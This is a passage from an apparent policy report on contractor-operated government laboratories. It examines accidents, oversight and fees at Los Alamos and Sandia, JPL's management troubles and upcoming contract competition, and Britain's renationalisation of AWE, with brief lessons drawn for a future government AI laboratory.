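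The repository received no waste from other nuclear sites for more than three years, so those sites had to store theirs longer. The Los Angeles Times estimated in 2016 that the long-term cost could exceed $2 billion, including keeping the repository open for extra years. The department also agreed to about $74 million in settlements with New Mexico. The operator lost most of its fee and later the contract, but taxpayers bore nearly all the cost of the accident.

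The department's investigators blamed Los Alamos and its local federal office, and also found poor safety management at the repository, which had a different operator. The department tightened its rules on what the repository could accept, and the laboratory later treated the dangerous drums it still had. A wrong word in a procedure can cause an accident under any kind of management, but here the work passed between a laboratory, a subcontractor and a repository, and each relied on someone else to check the chemistry.

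### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give independent advice about the Department of Energy's weapons sites. Its inspectors at the larger sites publish regular reports, and the energy secretary must answer its formal recommendations. But the board cannot fine an operator or close a building. By 2008 the board had told the department that it lacked confidence in Los Alamos's efforts to make safety systems reliable.

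For years the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has worried that an earthquake followed by a fire could release plutonium from the Los Alamos plutonium facility. It wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to strengthen the ventilation system so that it would keep drawing air through filters after such a disaster. In 2022 NNSA decided against the full upgrade, arguing that the building itself would hold in enough of the plutonium. The board questioned the calculations behind that argument.

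That dispute is only partly about the operator's performance, because the government owns the building and NNSA decides how much to spend on it. The board's staff have also reported repeated contamination from damaged gloves in the laboratory's gloveboxes. In June 2020, a year and a half after Triad began running the laboratory, a worker inhaled a significant amount of radioactive material and fourteen others needed checks.

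### Whether the contract causes the failures

Government-run sites have had similar failures. In 2008 a researcher at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Colorado, who had not been properly trained for the work, broke a vial of plutonium powder, spread contamination and washed some of the plutonium down a drain. In 2021 staff at the same agency's reactor in Maryland failed to lock a fuel element in place, and it overheated and partly melted. An Army laboratory in Utah mailed live anthrax to other laboratories for about a decade because its method for killing the bacteria was unreliable.

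In August 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were on the plane. The warheads were missing for about a day and a half before anyone noticed. Contractor operation cannot explain this lapse, because the military ran the entire operation.

These cases show that federal employees can make the same kinds of mistakes as contractors. It is unknown which group makes them more often, because nobody has counted incidents at government-run and contractor-run sites that do comparable amounts of dangerous work.

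Safety practices have differed among contractor-run sites with similar contracts. In 2005 the federal manager at Los Alamos told the Government Accountability Office that the laboratory was ten years behind the Department of Energy's other facilities in adopting safe working practices. Laboratory officials blamed a long-standing belief among employees that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary.

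Injury rates do not make the laboratories look especially dangerous. In the late 2010s the department's contractors reported about one injury or illness a year for every 100 full-time workers, compared with about three in private industry as a whole. Much of the contractors' work is in offices, so a fairer comparison is with private research companies, whose rate was also about one. But these rates count injuries such as falls and cuts, so they are almost no help in estimating the risk of a rare accident with plutonium.

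The rates also depend on people reporting injuries. In 2005 a Los Alamos employee inhaled acid fumes and went to the hospital, but did not tell managers for seven weeks. Critics who spoke to Lucibella and Levine thought the contract that began in 2006 encouraged underreporting, because accidents could hurt the laboratory's evaluation. A government manager can have a similar motive to hide problems, though without a fee at stake.

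The burst drum and the lost tapes were failures regardless of publicity, and outsiders found some of the worst lapses before the laboratory did. But public reporting also makes the nuclear laboratories look worse than organizations that publish less. GAO, the inspector general and the Safety Board all write about them, while a private company can often keep a near miss or a stolen file secret. A rise in reported incidents can even be a good sign if staff have become more willing to admit mistakes.

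Contractor operation makes already dangerous work riskier by adding boundaries between organizations, and at Y-12 and in the waste program, mistakes got through at those boundaries. The sponsor can reduce this risk by making one organization responsible for each safeguard and keeping enough experts to test whether that safeguard works. NNSA combined the security jobs at Y-12 only after three protesters broke in and showed that dividing them did not work.

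## Sandia under three corporate operators

Sandia has had two complete changes of operator. AT&T ran it from 1949 to 1993, Martin Marietta and its successor Lockheed Martin ran it until 2017, and Honeywell has run it since. The effects of a complete change can't be judged from the competitions at Los Alamos and Livermore, because the University of California belonged to every winning team there.

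Under all three companies, Sandia has engineered the nonnuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, such as the electronics that arm and fire a warhead. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Overview 2025* (2026) reports operating costs of $5.6 billion in fiscal year 2025 and a staff of about 16,300.

### Why a telephone company took the job

Sandia grew out of a Los Alamos unit that assembled atomic bombs outside Albuquerque. Officials of the Atomic Energy Commission toured the weapons sites in 1946 and 1947 and found that the ready stockpile they had expected did not exist. They wanted a bomb that troops could use in the field, and thought this would take factory management as well as scientists. The University of California, which then ran Sandia, was eager to leave because its regents thought a university should not work on ordnance in peacetime. This account comes from *Contracting in the National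 Interest* (Furman 1988), a history that Sandia published while AT&T still ran the laboratory.

AT&T had both a research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, and a manufacturing arm, Western Electric. A Bell Labs executive had studied Sandia for the commission and agreed that it needed industrial management, and Bell Labs' president sat on the commission's advisory committee. In May 1949 President Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, offering the company the chance to render "an exceptional service in the national interest."

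Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. Wilson pointed out that the government was trying to break up the combination it now wanted to hire. He asked for assurance that the contract would not count against AT&T in court. Justice Department officials said they had no antitrust objection to the contract, and Wilson recorded that the commission's chairman had hinted the department would not press its suit.

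Furman rejects the suspicion that AT&T took the job mainly to help its defense in the antitrust case. The Justice Department refused to postpone the case formally, though the case made little progress until 1951. In 1956 AT&T accepted strict regulation but kept Western Electric. The Defense Department became its ally in later antitrust disputes. This doesn't prove that AT&T and the government made a deal, but it shows that an operator that takes no fee can still have a lot to gain from the government's goodwill. A frontier AI developer facing lawsuits or new regulation could be in a similar position.

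### No fee in exchange for freedom

AT&T insisted on taking neither a profit nor a fee, partly because it feared acquiring DuPont's reputation for profiting from war. General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, wanted to pay a fee so that the government could make AT&T pay for its mistakes. Western Electric's negotiator refused, arguing that a company working without a fee should be free to run the laboratory by "good industrial practice," without a long list of cost rules.

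AT&T got most of the terms it wanted. The government reimbursed every cost unless the corporation's controlling officers had acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct. It also accepted liability for injuries and damage to outsiders, even when AT&T's negligence had caused them. AT&T formed a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 in capital and put the money into savings bonds. Furman writes that a US marshal who visited in 1979 could hardly believe that a box holding a $1,000 bond contained all of the corporation's assets.

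The company also accepted limits on its own business. Until a new contract in 1983, it could sell Sandia only communications equipment. The commission decided whether to patent Sandia's inventions and who would own the rights, while AT&T received a nonexclusive license to use the laboratory's government-owned patents.

AT&T mainly contributed experienced people and a way of organizing engineering. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the founders modeled the laboratory on Bell Laboratories, where researchers worked on products that a factory could make. Bell and Western Electric lent Sandia managers and specialists as needed. These people numbered 14 among 1,742 employees in November 1949 and about 70 by April 1953. By 1987 there were only 13 among 8,200, though they still held many of the top jobs.

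### Why AT&T left

In May 1992 AT&T announced that it would not seek another contract. Sandia's president, Al Narath, gave several reasons in *AT&T's Departure* (1992), published in the laboratory's newspaper, Sandia Lab News. He said AT&T was no longer a monopoly and had to worry about competitors and bad publicity. Sandia could largely manage itself by then, and other companies could supply what it still needed. The Department of Energy had also taken more direct control of its laboratories, which left the operator with less influence.

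The department was also pushing contractors to accept liability for accidents and pollution. C. Paul Robinson, then a vice president at Sandia, confirmed that this worried AT&T, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*. The company said little about its decision to leave, so these explanations come mostly from people at the laboratory.

Under the 1949 bargain, AT&T had given up a fee in return for freedom and protection from liability, and the government was now reducing both. A sponsor that wants a company to work without a fee probably has to give it more freedom than the Department of Energy was still willing to allow.

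### Lockheed Martin's fee

Martin Marietta, a defense contractor, won the competition to replace AT&T as Sandia's operator. It already ran Oak Ridge, and it promised to invest $9.5 million in a venture to commercialize Sandia's inventions. Sandia Lab News' *DOE Picks Martin Marietta to Manage Sandia* (1993) reported that the initial contract ran for five years from October 1, 1993. The company's chief executive, Norman Augustine, later co-chaired the panel on nuclear weapons governance. Narath remained Sandia's president.

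The new operator received $10.3 million in its first year. It merged with Lockheed in 1995, and the department extended the contract without competition in 1998 and 2003. By 2014 the possible fee was about $28 million a year.

A two-year extension that took effect in May 2014 kept the contractor's total fee almost the same but made much more of it fixed. *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee, Cuts Back on At-Risk* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that the fixed fee rose by $6.7 million to $25 million, while the performance-based fee fell from $9.8 million (about 35 percent of the total) to $2.8 million (10 percent).

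Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz wanted operators to work more for the public interest and less for the fee. An industry official quoted by Jacobson asked how the government could "bring the hammer down" on a company that would get its money anyway. The question was awkward because NNSA's field office at Sandia had accused the operator of misconduct 13 months earlier.

### The campaign against competition

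Sandia was accused of using federal money to avoid having to compete for its own contract, which was due to expire in September 2012. In 2009 laboratory managers formed a contract strategy team. They wanted Lockheed to keep the contract for seven more years, with the chance to earn another 12. If the department held a competition anyway, they planned to help Lockheed win it, including by trying to influence the criteria for judging bids.

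The team hired three consultants and listed people who could affect the decision. One consultant recommended lobbying Congress aggressively while keeping a low profile. Senior managers from Sandia and Lockheed met the head of NNSA, and a senior Sandia official made the case to a member of New Mexico's congressional delegation. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, the plan also targeted the friends, family and former colleagues of Energy Secretary Steven Chu.

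The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014) substantiated the accusation and concluded that the campaign appeared to violate federal law and procurement rules. Sandia replied that its managers had only been preparing to show that the laboratory deserved an extension, as any long-term contractor would. But Sandia's own lawyer had warned in 2004 that nobody could tolerate "even the suspicion" of the laboratory helping Lockheed compete at government expense. A 2010 email from a Sandia official mentioned using operating money "in the same way" to secure the 1998 and 2003 extensions.

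In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay $4,790,042 to settle the case, without admitting liability. The Department of Justice's *Sandia Corporation Agrees to Pay $4.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* (2015) dates the alleged lobbying to 2008 through 2012. A spokeswoman said the corporation had believed the costs were allowable but had "acted too early and too independently." Sandia Corporation planned to pay the settlement from award fees it had already received.

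The settlement equaled about two months of Lockheed's possible fee. Repeated extensions kept the company at Sandia until April 2017, four years and seven months after the contract's original end date. At about $28 million a year, Lockheed could earn up to $128 million in fees over that time. NNSA said it needed the 2014 extension to consider the results of several studies of how it managed its laboratories, and there is no proof that the lobbying influenced that decision.

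Lockheed's commercial interest explains only part of the case. Laboratory employees planned much of the campaign and may have sincerely thought a new operator would disrupt their work. But an FFRDC has to give its sponsor objective advice, and Sandia's managers could not do that about their own contract while working with the company that stood to lose it.

### How Honeywell won

NNSA finally held a competition in 2016. Lockheed bid again, against Boeing and a team of the University of New Mexico, the University of Texas and Texas A&M. Frank Klotz, who headed NNSA, said the contract had attracted "unprecedented interest," according to IEN's *Sandia Gets $2.6B Contract*.

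In December 2016, NNSA chose National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a Honeywell subsidiary, to run Sandia with support from Northrop Grumman and the Universities Research Association, a university consortium. NNSA valued the contract at $2.6 billion a year over ten years, including options. Most of that was the laboratory's budget. No bidder protested the decision, according to Defense Daily's *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award*. Honeywell took over on May 1, 2017.

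Honeywell already ran NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes most of the nonnuclear components that Sandia designs. One company now manages both the designers and the factory, much as AT&T had combined Bell Laboratories with Western Electric. This could help engineers catch designs that are hard to manufacture, but it could also make it harder for NNSA to get an independent account when a component fails.

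*NNSA makes early call to lock in Honeywell subsidiary to manage Sandia* (Leone, 2022) reports that the Sandia contract originally provided for fees of about $20 million to almost $25 million a year. NNSA's *FY2022 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2023) lists a higher actual fee, totaling $41.0 million, probably because the laboratory's work had grown well beyond the value in the original award. Livermore's operator can earn about twice as much for running a laboratory with a much smaller budget.

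### Comparing the three operators

| | AT&T | Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin | Honeywell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1949–1993 | 1993–2017 | Since 2017 |
| How it got the contract | The government asked | Competition, then extensions | Competition |
| Yearly fee | None | $10.3 million at first, about $28 million by 2014 | $41.0 million in fiscal year 2022 |
| How its time ended | It chose to leave | It lost a competition | Contract runs to April 30, 2027 |

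A higher fee did not clearly lead to better work. Honeywell's grades are slightly better than Lockheed's. Lockheed earned about 85 percent of its award fee from 2006 to 2011, based on the figures in NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories*. Honeywell earned 89 percent in fiscal year 2022 and 91 percent in 2023, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Performance Evaluation Summary*. It earned 92 percent in 2025. But most NNSA operators did about as well as Honeywell that year, so the difference may come from more generous grading. No such grades exist for most of the years AT&T ran Sandia.

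The record on weapons components is also hard to compare. In 2011 Sandia met 116 of its 118 main milestones, but Lockheed was late in telling NNSA about funding shortfalls in the B61 bomb's life-extension program. NNSA's *FY2021 Performance Evaluation Summary* (2022) records that Sandia, under Honeywell, helped produce the first unit of an upgrade to the Navy's W88 warhead in 2021. A first unit shows that a factory can build the design, but not whether the program was on time or within budget. NNSA reported that component output rose 26 percent in 2022, though this could reflect greater demand as much as better management.

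Sandia's research seems to have continued with little interruption when the operator changed, probably mainly because the scientists and equipment stayed. Its Z machine sends huge pulses of electricity through small samples to show how materials behave under extreme pressure. Scientists used it for three plutonium experiments in 2011 under Lockheed. Under Honeywell, they reached higher pressures and made more accurate measurements, according to NNSA's *SNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020).

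The lobbying case makes Lockheed's record on conduct the worst of the three. Honeywell has had a less serious problem with openness. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for fiscal year 2024 found that the operator had not consistently identified and reported its own problems, which NNSA relies on operators to do. AT&T had no fee to protect and did not fight to keep the contract. But federal auditing was much looser for most of AT&T's time, so misconduct like Lockheed's could have gone unnoticed.

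Changes at Sandia over the decades weaken the comparison between its operators. The lab added energy research in the 1970s and industrial partnerships after the Cold War, and it now has about nine times as many employees as in 1949. Oversight also became much stricter. Any of these changes could explain a difference between AT&T's Sandia and Honeywell's. Comparing the two most recent operators is fairer, and the available evidence shows no large difference in their technical performance.

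The choice of operator may have mattered most at the beginning, when Sandia needed engineering managers and AT&T could supply them. By 1992, Sandia's president thought the laboratory no longer depended on AT&T for leadership. A new government AI laboratory would be more like Sandia in 1949, so its first operator could have more influence than Sandia's later record suggests.

### What happens after April 2027

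Honeywell's contract had a five-year base term and five one-year options. In April 2022 NNSA used all five options at once, citing the need for continuity. By doing so, it gave up the chance to review Honeywell's performance before granting each extra year. A spokesman would not explain to Leone why yearly decisions would have disrupted the work.

The contract has no extension options left. In July 2026 the Department of Energy listed April 30, 2027, as both its current and its last possible end date. That list was out of date for Livermore, so it could be out of date for Sandia too, but NNSA does not appear to have announced an extension for Sandia since then.

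NNSA will very likely extend Honeywell's contract at least briefly, because it could not finish a normal competition by April. The handover to Honeywell alone took four months. Waiting until fiscal year 2036, the tentative date in NNSA's schedule, would require about nine more years of extensions, probably in at least two steps because FFRDC agreements are limited to five years. Honeywell would then have run Sandia for about 19 years after winning a single competition.

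## The Jet Propulsion Laboratory under Caltech

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in southern California has had only one operator, while Sandia has had three. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech), a private university in Pasadena, has run JPL since before NASA existed. JPL builds and flies robotic spacecraft, including the Voyager probes, now in interstellar space, and NASA's Mars rovers.

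The Planetary Society's *JPL at 90* (2026) traces the laboratory to Halloween 1936, when Caltech graduate students tried and failed to launch a small rocket in a canyon near Pasadena. The Army began funding their research, and in December 1958 it transferred the laboratory to the newly created NASA, though Caltech continued to operate it.

NASA's main field centers, such as Goddard in Maryland and Johnson in Texas, are government-operated, though contractors do much of the work there. JPL is the agency's only FFRDC. Its staff work for Caltech, and a NASA office at the site oversees the contract. The laboratory spent about $2.6 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. According to Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026), the contract to run it is NASA's largest.

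Unlike the weapons laboratories, JPL faces some competition for its work. NASA chooses many of its smaller planetary missions from rival proposals, and a scientist can propose a mission managed by JPL, a NASA center or Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Until 2026, however, NASA had never let anyone compete to run JPL itself.

### How NASA avoided looking for another operator

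The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA Should Reconsider the Award Evaluation Process and Contract Type* (2009) found that NASA had not properly carried out the search for alternatives that the FFRDC rules require. In a 2002 review, agency staff named two possible competitors to Caltech but never contacted them, and concentrated on the difficulties of leaving Caltech, such as settling old liabilities and getting NASA's records back. In 2008 staff did not consider competitors, because Caltech had earned extra time on its contract and they planned to look for alternatives closer to the contract's expiration.

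Caltech had earned that time through its yearly grades. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2008, it received 27 extra months and $97 million of a possible $110 million in award fees. A score of 91 in 2006 added nine months to the contract, while an 88 in 2007 added only three. The fees for those two years differed by $660,000. The six-month difference was worth about $750 million, but nearly all of that was the laboratory's budget, and at most about $11 million was fee.

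The auditors also thought NASA gave cost too little weight. NASA's rules required cost control to count for at least 25 percent of the grade, but the auditors calculated that it counted for 5 to 14 percent. One evaluator did not want to penalize Caltech's technical work, so he rated Caltech Good on a criterion where its costs had kept it from meeting even the Satisfactory standard.

NASA agreed to search for alternatives but awarded Caltech the current contract, which began in October 2018, without competition. The audit did not establish that another operator would have been better or cheaper, and NASA could not have known because it had not asked the two candidates it identified.

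### The Psyche delay

JPL's management problems became public in June 2022, when NASA abandoned that year's launch of Psyche, a roughly $1 billion mission to a metal-rich asteroid. The software for steering the spacecraft had arrived about eight months late, and the equipment for testing it did not work properly, so engineers could not finish the tests before the launch period ended.

NASA and JPL appointed a review board under Thomas Young, a retired NASA and Lockheed Martin executive. Its members spent 15 days at the laboratory and interviewed 77 people. The board was not fully independent, since five of its 16 members worked at JPL and another was a Caltech professor, but its findings were severe. NASA's *Psyche IRB Recommendations* (2022) reproduces the findings with replies from NASA and JPL.

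The board found that JPL had taken on more work than its staff could handle, with six large projects and many smaller ones in development at once. Psyche had no chief engineer for the whole project and nobody with overall technical responsibility for the steering system. Inexperienced people filled other important positions without enough guidance, and many workers were exhausted.

Several engineers had warned their managers, who expected them to prove there was a problem before the managers would change the budget or schedule. Managers were also reluctant to code any risk red, the most serious level. The pandemic made communication worse. Team members exchanged valuable information about the project at a Christmas party in 2021, their first meeting in person in over a year and a half.

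NASA also had a chance to act. A separate group of outside experts had identified the schedule as a risk at three formal reviews, the last in December 2020. The project team replied that it had dealt with the concern, and JPL, NASA headquarters and the experts themselves accepted this.

The board also criticized Caltech's part in running JPL. It wanted the university to evaluate JPL's director more rigorously each year, understand the laboratory's problems better and help solve them. Caltech's long tenure had not ensured close supervision, so a sponsor that hires a university to manage a laboratory needs to check that it is doing so.

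JPL corrected Psyche's problems quickly, but the correction partly depended on delaying another mission. The laboratory filled the two missing engineering posts, added experienced staff and changed how senior managers followed its projects. NASA postponed VERITAS, an unrelated mission to Venus, by about three years to free engineers and money. *JPL Wins Kudos for Response to Psyche IRB Recommendations* emphasizes the money, which NASA needed for Psyche's overrun. In June 2023 NASA announced that the board had reviewed the changes favorably, and Psyche launched on October 13 of that year.

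### Mars Sample Return

While JPL was recovering from Psyche, a much larger program, Mars Sample Return, was in trouble. It was meant to retrieve the tubes of rock, soil and air that the Perseverance rover has been collecting since 2021. A lander would carry a small rocket to Mars, the rocket would launch the tubes into orbit, and a European spacecraft would catch them and carry them to Earth. JPL managed the program and the lander, while other NASA centers worked on the rocket and the capture equipment.

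NASA had originally limited the American share of Mars Sample Return's cost to less than $3 billion. By July 2022 the program's estimate was $5.9 billion, and by May 2023 it was $7.2 billion. That September, the *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Independent Review Board-2 Final Report* (2023) put the probable cost at $8 billion to $11 billion. The board saw almost no chance of launching in 2027 and 2028 as planned. Launching in 2030 would take more than $1 billion a year for at least three years.

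In the board's view, JPL was not mainly to blame, because NASA had set an unrealistic budget and schedule from the start and had divided the work among organizations without making clear who was in charge. The board wanted JPL to keep leading the engineering that tied the parts together. NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) also found that NASA and the European Space Agency were having trouble sharing schedules and matching the progress of their designs. Replacing Caltech would not have solved these problems.

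The Senate was unwilling to pay the new price. For fiscal year 2024 it proposed $300 million for Mars Sample Return, down from $822 million the year before, while the House supported NASA's full request of $949 million. In November 2023 NASA told its centers and JPL to slow down and plan for the Senate's figure. In April 2024 NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, said that $11 billion was too expensive and that 2040 was too long to wait for the samples. NASA asked companies, JPL and its own centers for cheaper designs.

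In January 2025 NASA narrowed the choice to two ways of landing. One would reuse JPL's "sky crane," which lowers a vehicle to the ground on cables, and cost a total of $6.6 billion to $7.7 billion. The other would use a large commercial lander and cost $5.8 billion to $7.1 billion. NASA planned to choose between them in 2026, but in May 2025 the White House proposed canceling the program.

In January 2026, Congress passed a spending law for fiscal year 2026 that ended support for the existing program. The law provided $110 million for future Mars missions, partly to preserve technology that the program had been developing. This left the samples on Mars, some in a depot on the ground and others aboard Perseverance, with no funded mission to collect them.

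### Three rounds of layoffs

The cuts affected JPL's workforce before Congress had settled the 2024 budget. The laboratory let go of about 100 on-site contractors in January 2024 and began laying off its own employees the next month.

| Date | Employees laid off | Share of workforce | Main reason JPL gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 530, plus about 40 contractors | 8% | Expected cut to Mars Sample Return |
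| November 2024 | About 325 | 5% | Lower expected funding for fiscal year 2025 |
| October 2025 | About 550 | 11% | Restructuring to reduce costs |

JPL laid off about 1,400 employees in 20 months, more than a fifth of its workforce at the beginning of 2024. Judging by the percentages, about 4,500 remained after the last round of layoffs.

JPL had been severely short of engineers in 2022. The Psyche board's suggested ways to relieve the shortage included recruiting aggressively and accepting the risk of layoffs. The board also warned that lost expertise takes several years of training and mentoring to replace. JPL now risks another shortage if NASA gives it several large missions at once.

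JPL gets nearly all its money from NASA and can take only limited work from other agencies, so it had few other places to move people when one large program stopped. A company with many customers can also lose a contract and lay people off, but it is freer to look for new business. *Management of the JPL Contract* (Rosenbaum and Gallagher, 2026), a memo to staff, described a new way to take on more work for outside agencies and donors. This may help, but it would take many small projects to replace a program that was expected to need over $1 billion a year.

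Mars Sample Return was only part of the reason for the layoffs. Four of the six large projects that the Psyche board counted in 2022 had launched by the end of July 2025, including Psyche and the Europa Clipper mission to Jupiter. Their development teams would have needed new work in any case. The failure of Mars Sample Return removed the biggest source of that work just as the other projects were finishing.

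Because JPL's staff are Caltech employees, Caltech could make the cuts under ordinary employment law, without the lengthy procedures that protect civil servants. NASA's own centers also lost staff. Nearly 4,000 civil servants accepted offers to leave the agency in 2025, after the administration sought a smaller workforce. A sponsor can shrink either kind of laboratory, but at JPL it can let the operator choose whom to dismiss.

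A government AI laboratory could be as exposed as JPL if it depended on one agency and a few very expensive training programs. Its researchers would probably find other jobs more easily, so they would be harder to rehire.

### Private firms that want the engineers and the missions

Space companies had been hiring away JPL's experienced people before the layoffs. The Psyche board found that these firms offered much higher salaries and quick promotion, and some were close enough that an engineer could change jobs without moving. JPL was losing people in software, robotics and steering systems, the specialties its projects needed most. The long-term contracts meant to help FFRDCs keep expert staff were not enough at JPL once private firms wanted the same skills.

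Companies also want the missions. After NASA asked for cheaper ways to retrieve the Mars samples, the launch company Rocket Lab offered to do it for less than $4 billion, and Lockheed Martin later offered a fixed price of under $3 billion. Both were sales proposals that NASA never tested. *NASA Selects Industry Partners to Develop Next-Generation Mars Mobility Systems* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NASA chose seven companies in July 2026 to develop concepts for advanced Mars vehicles. These concepts are a long way from working rovers, but rovers are what JPL is best known for.

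The case for having an FFRDC weakens as more companies become able to do such work as well as JPL, but it is still fairly strong for the hardest missions. Lockheed Martin built two successful Mars landers under JPL's management, but no company has landed on Mars independently.

Psyche also showed that adapting a commercial product can be difficult. Maxar, which had built many satellites for Earth orbit but nothing for deep space, supplied the spacecraft's structure, power and propulsion for a fixed price. Maxar knew less about its older designs than JPL expected, and the two discovered late that they had different ideas of what the test equipment would do. The board concluded that a fixed price works only if both sides understand in detail what the supplier will deliver. That understanding is easier to reach for a standard satellite than for a new kind of spacecraft.

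### The first competition for the contract

On May 22, 2026, NASA (2026) announced that it would open the next JPL contract to competition. It said that the growth of the space industry might have created a viable market for running the laboratory, and that it wanted faster and cheaper missions. NASA plans to keep the laboratory as an FFRDC at its present site.

Caltech's contract runs until September 30, 2028, and could be worth up to $30 billion over its ten years. The timetable in NASA's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Competitive Procurement* (2026) leaves more than two years between the announcement and the start of the new contract:

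| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Draft statement of work | September 29, 2026 |
| Meeting with possible bidders at JPL | October 21–23, 2026 |
| Draft request for proposals | Early 2027 |
| Final request for proposals | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Proposals due | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Award | Early 2028 |
| New contract begins | October 1, 2028 |

Caltech has said it will bid. Dave Gallagher, who became JPL's director in June 2025 after Laurie Leshin resigned, still led the laboratory when NASA made its announcement. Caltech has a new president, the astrophysicist Ray Jayawardhana, whom JPL introduced to the staff on July 1 in *Caltech Welcomes Astrophysicist Ray Jayawardhana as New President* (2026). Gallagher and Caltech's previous president told employees that the recent restructuring and cost cuts had put JPL in a good position, with as many as five launches planned for 2028. A change of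 operator in October 2028 could therefore come during an unusually busy year.

Lockheed Martin, Boeing, MITRE (a nonprofit that runs six FFRDCs) and several universities registered for a briefing about the contract in July 2025. Registering did not commit them to bid. The Planetary Society reported in November 2026 that Texas A&M University, a partner in running Los Alamos, had submitted a bid. NASA has not yet asked for proposals, so the submission was probably an expression of interest.

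A new operator would inherit most of JPL's staff and an aging site. Gallo notes that 64 percent of the laboratory's facilities are at least 50 years old. The operator would still depend on NASA's budget, and no bidder can promise to protect the laboratory from another canceled program. Lockheed Martin or Boeing would bring experience in building spacecraft, but JPL helps NASA manage and judge the work of such companies. NASA would have to decide whether a company that sells it spacecraft could also run the laboratory that helps evaluate them.

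## The return of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment to state control

NASA may replace JPL's operator in 2028, but it still plans to hire one. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in 2021, when it took over the company that ran its nuclear weapons laboratory.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes, maintains and dismantles the warheads for Britain's Trident missiles, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The state ran it until 1993, contractors ran it for the next 28 years, and the state now owns the operator. The American weapons laboratories don't allow this comparison between state and contractor operation, because contractors have always run them.

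### From Hunting-BRAE to the ministry

The ministry first hired the company Hunting-BRAE to operate the establishment. The Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace (2020), told Parliament that the ministry awarded AWE Management Ltd a 25-year contract in 1999 after a competition. The contract began in 2000. By 2020 Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of AWE Management, while Jacobs, an engineering firm, and Serco, a British outsourcing company, each owned 24.5 percent.

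In July 2019 the ministry used a contract clause that let it consider other ways of running the establishment. It told Serco of its decision on the night of October 30, 2020, and Wallace announced it three days later. The ministry took ownership on July 1, 2021, about four years before the contract would have ended.

### A state-owned company with its own staff

AWE Management's subsidiary, AWE plc, employed the staff and held the nuclear site licenses, so the ministry could take over the subsidiary and leave both in place. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent safety regulator, AWE plc still runs the sites under a contract with the ministry, which owns the land and buildings. AWE is neither an ordinary GOCO nor a GOGO, because the government owns the operator but the operator is still a separate company.

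The Atomic Weapons Establishment is a non-departmental public body, so its employees are public servants but not civil servants. *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary by Tom Plant and Matthew Harries for the defense think tank RUSI, explains that the Ministry of Defence could instead have made it an executive agency. Its staff would then have been civil servants, and the ministry would have had tighter control over daily spending.

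Keeping AWE as a separate company also kept it under an independent regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR licenses defense sites that outside organizations operate, but it cannot legally regulate nuclear safety at sites the Ministry of Defence runs itself, which a regulator inside the ministry oversees.

The ministry now controls the company mainly through its board, which the private shareholders used to supply. The Defence Secretary approves the company's strategy and can dismiss a director with immediate effect. UKGI, which manages the government's shareholdings, helped recruit the new board and now shares the role of shareholder with the ministry, according to its *Atomic Weapons Establishment*. The board still drew on people from contractor-run laboratories. One member, Stephen Rottler, was a director of Triad, which operates Los Alamos, and a former deputy director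 of Sandia.

### Pay, pensions and the cost of leaving the contract

AWE is exempt from the civil service's pay rules and negotiates pay with its unions, although central government must still approve the terms of its annual pay award. In the year to March 2025 its chief executive received about £450,000, and one employee below board level earned £477,000, according to AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). The typical employee earned about £53,000. AWE has therefore kept much of a contractor's freedom over pay without having a private operator.

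Current employees can join a pension plan in which the payout depends on contributions and investment returns. The company's older plan, which promises fixed benefits, had a deficit of £209 million in March 2024 and £97 million a year later. The ministry put in £30 million in 2023–24 to cover the company's payments toward the deficit. It probably bore most pension costs under the old contract too, so this was not necessarily an extra cost of public ownership.

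The amount the ministry paid to end the contract early is harder to establish. *UK Government To Renationalize Atomic Weapons Establishment* (Overt Defense, 2020) reports that Serco told investors losing the contract would leave the group's 2021 profits broadly in line with forecasts. The loss was therefore small for Serco, but the forecast does not show how much taxpayers paid.

### How a warhead building came to cost £1.8 billion

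The ministry gave general reasons for its decision: better value for money, a closer relationship with AWE and, as DW's *UK to retake direct control of nuclear warheads site* (2020) reported, more "agility" in the nuclear program. More specific evidence had appeared ten months earlier in *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

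The largest of the three construction projects the auditors examined was MENSA, a building at Burghfield where workers will assemble and dismantle warheads. The ministry approved it in 2011 at £734 million. By October 2019 the forecast cost was £1.806 billion, and the completion date had moved back more than six years, to 2023. Meanwhile, the ministry expected to spend £21 million over four years to keep the old facility acceptable to the regulator.

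The ministry assigned each part of the increase to its main cause:

| Cause of MENSA's cost increase | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting construction before the requirements or designs were clear | £399 million | 37% |
| Changes in project management or commercial approach | £150 million | 14% |
| Extra fees for the main contractor | £97 million | 9% |
| Contractors' failure to deliver on time or to the required quality | £87 million | 8% |
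| Other | £339 million | 32% |
| Total | £1,072 million | 100% |

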